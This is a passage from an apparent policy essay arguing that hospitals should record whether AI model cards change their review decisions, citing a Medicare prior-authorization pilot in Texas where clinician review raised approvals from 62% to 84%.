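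That is a good argument for giving committees the information, although it too lacks data. The California Department of Justice does not cite a case in which a hospital used a model card to reject or restrict a tool. Hospitals could settle the question by recording whether the card changed their decision on each tool they review. They could also log how often staff overrule a tool in use. Nonalgorithmic gives an example from a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the share rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. The clinicians therefore approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not, which a card the vendor wrote before the pilot could not have shown.
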